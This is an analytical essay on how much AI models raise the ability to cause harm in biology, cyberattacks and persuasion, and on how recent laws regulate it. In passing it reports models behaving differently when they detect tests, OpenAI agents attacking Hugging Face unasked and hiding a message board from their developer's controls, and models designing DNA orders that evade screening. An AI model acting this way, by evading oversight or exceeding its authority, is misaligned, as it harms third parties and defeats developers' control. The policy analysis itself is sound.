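Suppose 20,000 people a year try to open electronic locks that aren't theirs, and 2% would succeed with a search engine and 2.5% with a chatbot. The uplift is half a percentage point, far too small for an experiment with a hundred volunteers to detect. But if everyone switched from the search engine to the chatbot, 500 people a year would get in instead of 400.

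Now suppose that 100 people a year try to make a weapon that needs a rare material. Each has to get the plan right and obtain the material. The chatbot raises the chance of a correct plan from 10% to 60%.

| Source of help | Chance of a correct plan | Chance of getting the material | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Chatbot | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 |
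| Search engine | 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Chatbot | 60% | 1 in 100 | 0.6 |

If one person in 10,000 can get the material, the chatbot adds about one successful attack every 200 years. If one in 100 can, it adds about one every two years, even though it helps just as much with the plan. So a sixfold uplift on one step is weak evidence of the danger until somebody has estimated the other steps. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot helps only with the plan. If it can also help people find a careless seller, it raises the chance of getting the material as well.

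Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that has a model with a group that doesn't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this method as a direct application of the idea of marginal uplift. Choosing the right comparison is hard. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) criticised earlier work on AI and bioterrorism for never comparing models with what is already on the internet, and for ignoring defences such as controls on raw materials.

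Developers still disagree about what to compare a new model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model with Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can already download, in a test that gave novices five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. This is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds, but if every developer compares its model with the previous release, each one can look harmless while the total increase in people's ability to do harm keeps growing. Anthropic instead compares its recent models with the tools people had in 2023, which shows the total increase but makes it harder to say what any single release contributes.

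### Plans on paper

The first controlled studies, in 2024, found little evidence that chatbots helped. RAND, an American research organisation, asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Experts then scored the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that there was no statistically significant difference between the two sets of plans, so chance could explain any gap.

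OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of them GPT-4. The model improved the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are much weaker than current ones.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. People who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%.

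Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but the company thought it was too close to rule out danger and released the model with stricter safeguards. The caution was reasonable because such small groups give imprecise estimates. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points for both the 25% and 63% averages. If those margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 6.

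The ratio of scores also doesn't measure how much more often participants succeeded with the model. Every participant, with or without the model, made at least one critical mistake, so the uplift in this trial was zero if measured strictly as the chance of producing a workable plan. The research group Epoch AI concluded that developers' tests of this kind don't provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests leave out the physical work. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards, since the tests couldn't rule out the danger either.

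### Hands in a laboratory

Before 2026, the public experiments in real laboratories were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures. Anthropic reported that the model made no visible difference and that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.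 The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the models didn't visibly help people finish. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

The models may still have helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks and reached nearly every intermediate step more often. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical one 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely to succeed with a model) to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have detected this only about 36% of the time. It is better evidence against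 a very large uplift than against a modest one.

Other details suggest why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, probably because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. The models often made mistakes on the DNA analysis task, and novices had trouble spotting them. People who used the models more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some faith in them, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

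The results look very different when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. Some participants could find a few of the answers online, and everyone knew whether they had a model, but neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold gap.

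The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so the uplift could grow as people learn to ask better questions or let the model do the work. But someone still has to do laboratory work by hand, at least until automated laboratories become common.

The organiser who described the laboratory trial for METR (2026) said it was run because of the gap between tests and practice. By early 2025 an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew what that meant for a beginner at a bench. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, is more worried than the trial's results would suggest. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in the institute's internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks,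 and models were better than experts with doctorates at working out why an experiment had failed. But how much a model helps also depends on how many novices would have succeeded without one, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of that.

Even a reliable figure for laboratory uplift wouldn't directly show how much the risk of attack rises. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Those are guesses, but they reflect the same reasoning as the table above, since a would-be attacker also needs materials, a place to work and the will to carry out an attack.

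### Newer models and trained users

The novices in the laboratory trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Developers have since tested stronger models, mostly through written tasks and mostly with trained biologists.

In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, none of them weapons specialists, to write a complete laboratory procedure for recreating a difficult virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April. Graders checked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 mistakes and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the group with only the internet. The best procedure still contained two of these mistakes, and Anthropic says even a perfect procedure would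 be hard to carry out.

By September, experts testing Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the plans they developed with it as largely feasible. The biologists among them gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved experts meaningful time. Nobody rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. In a separate exercise, teams planned a defence against an invented crop disease. Anthropic reports that graders couldn't reliably tell the teams of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and that seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is weak evidence, because the exercise involved only five biologists and no group without a model, but it suggests that a trained person can now work outside their own field much more easily.

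Trained users also seem better at catching a model's mistakes. Mythos 5.1 sometimes produced doses and yields that were guesses, and people who knew how to challenge it were more likely to notice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions. This is a problem for regulators, because the best public trial tested complete novices, who may benefit least.

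Anthropic's own assessment has changed accordingly. Its safety report on Mythos 5 says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company considers its 2025 models to have been well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but can't give the same assurance about today's. Anthropic now blocks a wide range of biology questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. It blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily. Such research can lead to vaccines, so the block may have stopped an honest scientist.

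These findings could be wrong in either direction. Developers test their own models, and may want them to look either safe or impressive. In an outside review, a group called MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on people failing to get good advice from it, and calls for larger trials and independent assessment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that newer models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, so a poor result may underestimate what a model can do.

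### When the answer is the tool

In biology, a model's answer is a set of instructions that a person may carry out badly, but in computer security it can be a program that performs the attack. The attacker needs only a computer and a connection. Some of the damage can be physical, since hospitals and power companies depend on their computers.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it exhausted most existing tests. Anthropic turned instead to searching real software for unreported flaws. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the model helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox web browser, compared with 22 that an earlier Claude Opus model had found. Of those 22, 14 were serious, but nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were, so the numbers may exaggerate the improvement. Epoch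 AI warns against confusing the ability to find a flaw with the ability to exploit it.

AISI tested whether models could carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking problems, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested a month later, captured the network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

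The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was watching for or responding to intruders. AISI concluded that the model can exploit weakly protected systems and planned to add defenders to later tests. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* stresses that the model couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. Real companies can be vulnerable too, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, though that attack involved hundreds of agents.

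AISI tested what the model could do by itself, so its results don't directly measure marginal uplift. For someone with no hacking skills, the uplift against a weakly protected network must be large, because they would almost certainly fail without the model. For a professional, the model mostly saves time, though saving 20 hours per target could let a small gang attack many more companies. The uplift also depends heavily on what other models can do, as the dispute over Fable's safeguards showed.

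Models also help defenders, who can use them to find and repair the same flaws. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start early. The advantage depends on defenders getting the model first and installing the repairs. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run but warns that the transition may be tumultuous.

### Changing somebody's mind

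A model that argues well could also do harm by persuading people to commit violence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with a model that was trying to change their minds. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average.

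The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Conversations with the models moved opinions about three points more than 200-word messages the models wrote. The three-point difference is a better estimate of what conversation adds, because a person who wants to influence voters could also hand out leaflets, though the models wrote the messages in this comparison too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares models with skilled people and finds that the models are more persuasive.

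Models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Restricting only the largest models wouldn't help much, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as a much larger one.

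A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect on their survey answers remained. Because most of the effect faded, Brandeis's remedy of more speech may still work. The study provides little evidence about physical harm, because its participants were paid to talk with a model, and a shift of a few points on a survey is very different from attacking someone.

### Guarding the materials

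Governments often control the materials instead of the instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, much as Mill wanted poison sellers to record their buyers. The Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI called for stronger screening of this kind.

Screening DNA orders has clear advantages over controlling what models write. There are far fewer DNA manufacturers than people who can question a model, and refusing an order stops an attacker whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a library or a foreign model that no American licence covers. Screening also doesn't restrict what students can read, and no court has to decide whether an order for DNA is speech. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends studying the whole chain, including materials, skills and laboratories, because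 a model's knowledge of biology is only one part of it.

Screening fails if the buyer can go to a company that doesn't check, or has a benchtop machine that makes DNA. It also does little against a government programme or an employee who already has access to a dangerous organism. Physical barriers are also falling, since DNA is cheaper to order and standard kits have simplified laboratory work. Anthropic describes the old difficulty of getting materials as a "passive" defence against biological attacks. As in the table, the same uplift in information is more dangerous when that defence is weaker.

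A model might also help a buyer get past the screening. In a 2025 test, Anthropic found that its models could design orders that would escape detection or orders that would work, but never orders that would do both. In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one of ten organisms, but Anthropic doubts that the scores show what would work in reality and plans to drop the test. Screeners therefore need to improve along with the models, and they need access to the same models to do it.

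Harm done through software or persuasion usually requires no material that could be controlled. A company can still protect the target by fixing software and requiring approval before sensitive commands run, but an attacker doesn't need a licence to use a computer. Controlling the model therefore matters much more for these harms than for those that require materials that can be controlled.

### Where information was scarce

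Building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry, as Judge Warren accepted, and that has always been a bigger obstacle than a lack of information. A chatbot can't supply that industry. Lock-picking is the opposite case, because almost anyone can get the tools, and the instructions are already in books. A chatbot mostly saves people the trouble of looking them up, so any harm it adds comes from the number of users.

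In 2025, novices in biology mostly lacked practical skill. The two groups in the laboratory trial finished at about the same low rate, although one had far better information. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds the same pattern across studies, with models adding a lot of information, substantial help with design, and a small and uncertain amount of help with the whole process of making a weapon. A trained biologist already has some of the practical skill and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field, which current models supply well. So the case for restricting answers is stronger for detailed, expert-level help than for general facts, many of which are already public.

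In computer security, attackers were limited by expertise and the hours of skilled work needed to apply it. A model can now supply both, at least against poorly defended systems, and this is where its output comes closest to being a physical capability. In persuasion, campaigns always had plenty of arguments but lacked patient, well-informed people to talk with each voter. Models can fill that role too, but the voter still has to be convinced.

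## How do recent AI laws draw the line?

Legislators have mostly handled these distinctions by listing the disasters they fear. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law made California the first American state to regulate catastrophic risks from AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB 53 Passes the Legislature*. It covers both an AI's answers and its actions, but sets different conditions for each.

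### Expert help and unsupervised conduct

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must plan for "catastrophic risk". Under the definition reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

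- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The first item concerns informational outputs, since a person still has to build the weapon. The second concerns agentic action. If a chatbot explains a flaw in an electronic lock, SB 53 doesn't apply, even if thieves use the explanation to rob many buildings, because it doesn't help anyone make one of the four kinds of weapon. If an unsupervised agent exploited the same flaw to steal more than $1 billion worth of goods, SB 53 would cover the risk.

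The definition leaves out cyberattacks that people direct. Suppose a gang asks a model for an attack program, checks it and launches it against a hospital network. This falls outside the definition because the model didn't help with a listed weapon and the gang supervised the attack. The gap is serious because the legislature named AI-enabled hacking as a danger in its findings.

The law doesn't define "meaningful," so the word will also cause disputes. A company might argue that an employee who clicked "allow" on every step was meaningfully supervising its agent.

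### Facts that are already public

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that a model provides if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source. Another foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model, doesn't count as a source. The exclusion is a rough legal test for marginal uplift.

The exclusion applies only to information, so if an agent on its own attacks a power company using a method from a public website, the developer can't rely on the method being public. Under the rule about other models, a developer also can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that Kimi K3 gives it too.

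SB 53's exclusion is hardest to apply when a model combines scattered facts. Suppose a model draws on 40 published papers to write a workable plan for a weapon. Each fact is public, but the plan isn't available elsewhere in a similar form, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover it. Judge Warren reasoned similarly about Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article. But if the user instead asks 40 separate questions and gets one published fact each time, the exclusion would seem to cover every answer, although the user ends up with much the same material. The law doesn't specify whether to compare single answers or whole conversations with public sources.

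The exclusion for public information is also hard to apply to advice on a particular problem. A novice whose experiment has failed may describe it to a chatbot and learn what went wrong. No book discusses that experiment, but textbooks may explain the general principle. If it is enough for the principle to be public, the exclusion covers some of the most useful help a model can give. If the advice itself must already be public, the exclusion covers little more than facts and quotations.

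California's earlier bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), used different words. It excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the large models it covered, so smaller models counted as public sources. *My takes on SB 1047* argues that this made the exclusion very wide, since smaller models already gave ordinary people nearly all available information. Under that reading, a developer would be responsible for a large model's answer only if the model had done almost original intellectual work.

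SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information rules out all foundation models as sources, but it also drops the "ordinary person" standard. A fact in an obscure specialist journal may now count as public even if hardly anyone could find or understand it. Pointing people to such facts can be dangerous, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The exclusion could also grow by accident, because it isn't clear whether a chatbot's answer still counts as coming from a foundation model once somebody posts it on a website.

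These uncertainties would be unacceptable in a law that sent people to prison for something they said. They matter less in SB 53, where the definition mainly determines which risks a company must plan for and report. A careful company can include the doubtful cases in its plan without blocking every answer.

### The vetoed bill and New York's retreat

SB 1047 went much further. Its list of "critical harms" covered mass casualties from the same four kinds of weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model could cause such damage by "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack, so the bill would have covered the hospital gang if its target counted as critical infrastructure. The list also included other harms of comparable severity and serious crimes by models acting with "limited" human oversight, a looser phrase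 than SB 53's.

Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms, build a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The attorney general could have sued for damages and for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations.

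The bill was closer to a duty of care than to a licence, because developers didn't need permission to release a model, but the state could enforce the duty before anybody was injured. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which discussed an earlier draft, argued that the bill would survive a free speech challenge because it restricted model weights for what they enable people to do, not for anything they express, so courts should apply at most intermediate scrutiny. It also described versions that might fail, such as one in which officials rejected every developer's safety certificate without reading it.

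That defence depends partly on the claim that no one is speaking through the weights or the outputs. If a court disagreed, the ban on "precise instructions" would look like a restriction on content. As a fallback, *Lawfare* points out that courts have allowed restrictions on speech that helps criminals or foreign terrorists. But those cases usually required knowledge or intent, while SB 1047 required only that the developer had acted unreasonably.

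Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them. SB 53 also covers models according to the computing power used to train them, so the more important change was dropping SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to an article on JD Supra. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the act's original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusion for public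 information. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The regulator has no stated power to refuse a complete filing because a model is dangerous, so this is registration rather than licensing. A similar requirement for newspapers would still be very hard to defend.

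### What developers have to do

Both state laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, and protect unreleased weights. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also regularly send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models.

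Both laws let a company choose its own thresholds instead of setting a safety standard that its models have to meet. The company breaks the law if it ignores those thresholds or makes misleading statements about them. The consumer protection lawsuits against OpenAI have a weakness, which is that they depend on the company having made promises. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to make commitments on ten subjects, though those commitments can be modest.

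Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states require them to warn the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The category is narrow, covering harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or tampering with model weights if someone is injured or killed. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

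The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much this can leave out. Nobody appears to have been physically hurt, and nothing suggests losses of $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. OpenAI could argue that agents using their own message board evaded its controls without deceiving it, and the state could argue that hiding the board was deceptive. A law meant to give early warning should make clear whether such a case must be reported.

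Requiring plans and reports interferes with speech less than banning content does because the model can still answer any question. A mistaken requirement wastes a company's time but doesn't keep lawful information from readers. Courts also tend to be more tolerant of laws that make a business disclose facts about its product than of laws that stop it from speaking.

Disclosure laws have one disadvantage, though, which is that a state defending a ban on dangerous AI answers can argue that no one is speaking when an AI answers, but it can't argue this about a safety report written by the company's own employees. The First Amendment plainly covers a law that compels such a report, and the dispute is over how strictly a judge should review the law.

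### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

California's AB 2013 has become the main test. Since January 2026, it has required companies that offer generative AI in the state to publish a general description of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

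Courts have three tests for such laws, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out:

| Test | When a court may apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about what a business sells | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other rules on commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
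| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, he noted that the Ninth Circuit has allowed compelled disclosures even when the words don't offer anything for sale. xAI had cited a remark in a legislative analysis to argue that the law's real purpose was to root out bias. Bernal found that the remark came from a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the law required companies to discuss bias.

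California's victory was limited. Bernal hesitated to apply *Zauderer*, which began as a case about misleading advertising, and used *Central Hudson* instead. He thought it was too early to decide whether the state had asked for more than it needed, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later in the case.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that would undermine other disclosure laws too. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its July brief, which argued that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision by the end of the year, but none appears to have come by early December.

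The Ninth Circuit has been suspicious of laws that make companies report judgments. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products pose to children. But in 2019 it allowed a city to make shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might lead to radiation exposure above federal guidelines. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more comfortable with making companies disclose how a product works than with making them describe it as harmful.

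SB 53 requires companies to disclose both simple facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, and contested judgments, such as whether the model could help kill more than 50 people. A company could compare that risk assessment to the blocked reports on children. The state's best reply is that SB 53 lets the company define its own thresholds and describe its own practices, and that the judges in the social media case suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. That reply is strong for the framework but weaker for the published risk results. If a court struck down the requirement to publish those results, the duty to follow a framework would be easier to defend, since it concerns what a company does.

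### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go beyond disclosure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

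Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval from officials before releasing an advanced model. This would give the current informal system of federal testing a legal basis.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan introduced the original in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version would have overridden some new state laws on auditing and incident reports, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The revision would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor.

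The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest of these measures. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs said this emergency power was for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

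The same proposal would also impose liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues' description suggests that Hugging Face could use this rule, since OpenAI's agents attacked it without anyone at OpenAI asking them to. The forager who ate the wrong mushroom probably couldn't, because he was the user and the chatbot only gave him an answer. The widow suing over the Florida shooting is a third party, but a court would have to decide whether helping the attacker plan was an "action" by ChatGPT. The liability rule therefore seems to come close to separating speech from action, while the power to block a release applies to the whole model.

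Another part of the draft would let federal officials require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Officials could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let officials ban fully automated AI research. These rules would apply before there was any output to classify. A company could still object on free speech grounds if the rules stopped researchers from writing or sharing algorithms.

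Mark and Scher doubt that federal agencies can write rules fast enough to keep up with AI. The SAFE AI Act illustrates the problem. Its emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months.

### The European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes similar duties but uses a broader idea of harm. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine companies and require them to restrict or withdraw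 a model.

The EU AI Act doesn't treat information and action as separate categories. One recital mentions lower barriers to developing weapons alongside models that use tools to control physical systems. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

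Manipulation doesn't appear in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice covers models that distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, which makes persuasion a possible systemic risk alongside chemical weapons. An American law that required companies to make their models less persuasive would face Scanlon's objection and probably strict scrutiny. The European approach responds to models' real ability to persuade, but it gives officials more influence over political conversation.

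The code also has no exact equivalent of California's public information exclusion. Its account of weapons risk includes making an attack significantly easier for malicious people, so a model that organises public facts can count even if it reveals nothing new. The code therefore handles the case of the 40 published papers better than SB 53 does. But its standard is less certain, because almost any useful explanation makes something easier and companies must judge what is significant.

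The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, much as AB 2013 does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive separately covers compensation for injuries.

### Punishing the reader

These AI laws apply to companies, but section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime for a person to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such material online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

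Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), a prisoner said he had collected information on explosives to provoke the staff. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this wasn't a reasonable excuse. But it limited the offence to information that by its nature offers practical help to terrorists and calls for an explanation, so a street map isn't enough. Journalism and academic research can be reasonable excuses.

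People can be convicted over material that is publicly available. Terence Brown sold CDs of bomb-making and other material that he had gathered from the internet, and in 2011 the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. Juries can be more forgiving, as in 2017, when one acquitted Josh Walker, a student who had printed part of a bomb manual for a role-playing game at his university. But Walker still had to stand trial, which is a heavy burden for reading something many others have read.

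Britain's section 58 would easily cover a curious user who asks a chatbot for a bomb recipe and saves the answer. The developer may be harder to prosecute under it, because the recipe may not exist as a document until the user asks for it, and a file of weights is not obviously a "record" of everything the model can write. In the United States, section 842(p) covers only people who pass such information on, and possessing a manual is generally lawful.

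The laws and proposals attach their rules at different points between the training of a model and the use of what it produces:

| Law or proposal | What it regulates | When it applies | Whether form matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers' safety plans, risk disclosures and incident reports | Before release, during internal use and after incidents | Yes: expert help counts only for listed weapons, and most other harms require unsupervised conduct |
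| RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, on the same terms |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, safeguards and unreasonably risky releases | From before training onwards | Partly: instructions for some cyberattacks counted as well as the attacks |
| AB 2013 | Descriptions of training data | When a company offers a system to the public | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Mainly around release | Not for blocking, which applies to the whole model |
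| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Release itself, through required approval | Before release | Not for approval, which applies to the whole model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Development, release and injuries to third parties | From development until after an injury | Not for blocking, but liability covers unintended actions |
| EU AI Act and code | Testing and reduction of systemic risks | Throughout a model's life | Little: the code includes persuasion as well as weapons and cyberattacks |
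| Terrorism Act, section 58 | A person's collection, possession or viewing of information | Before any attack | Yes: it covers documents and records, but not what somebody has memorised |
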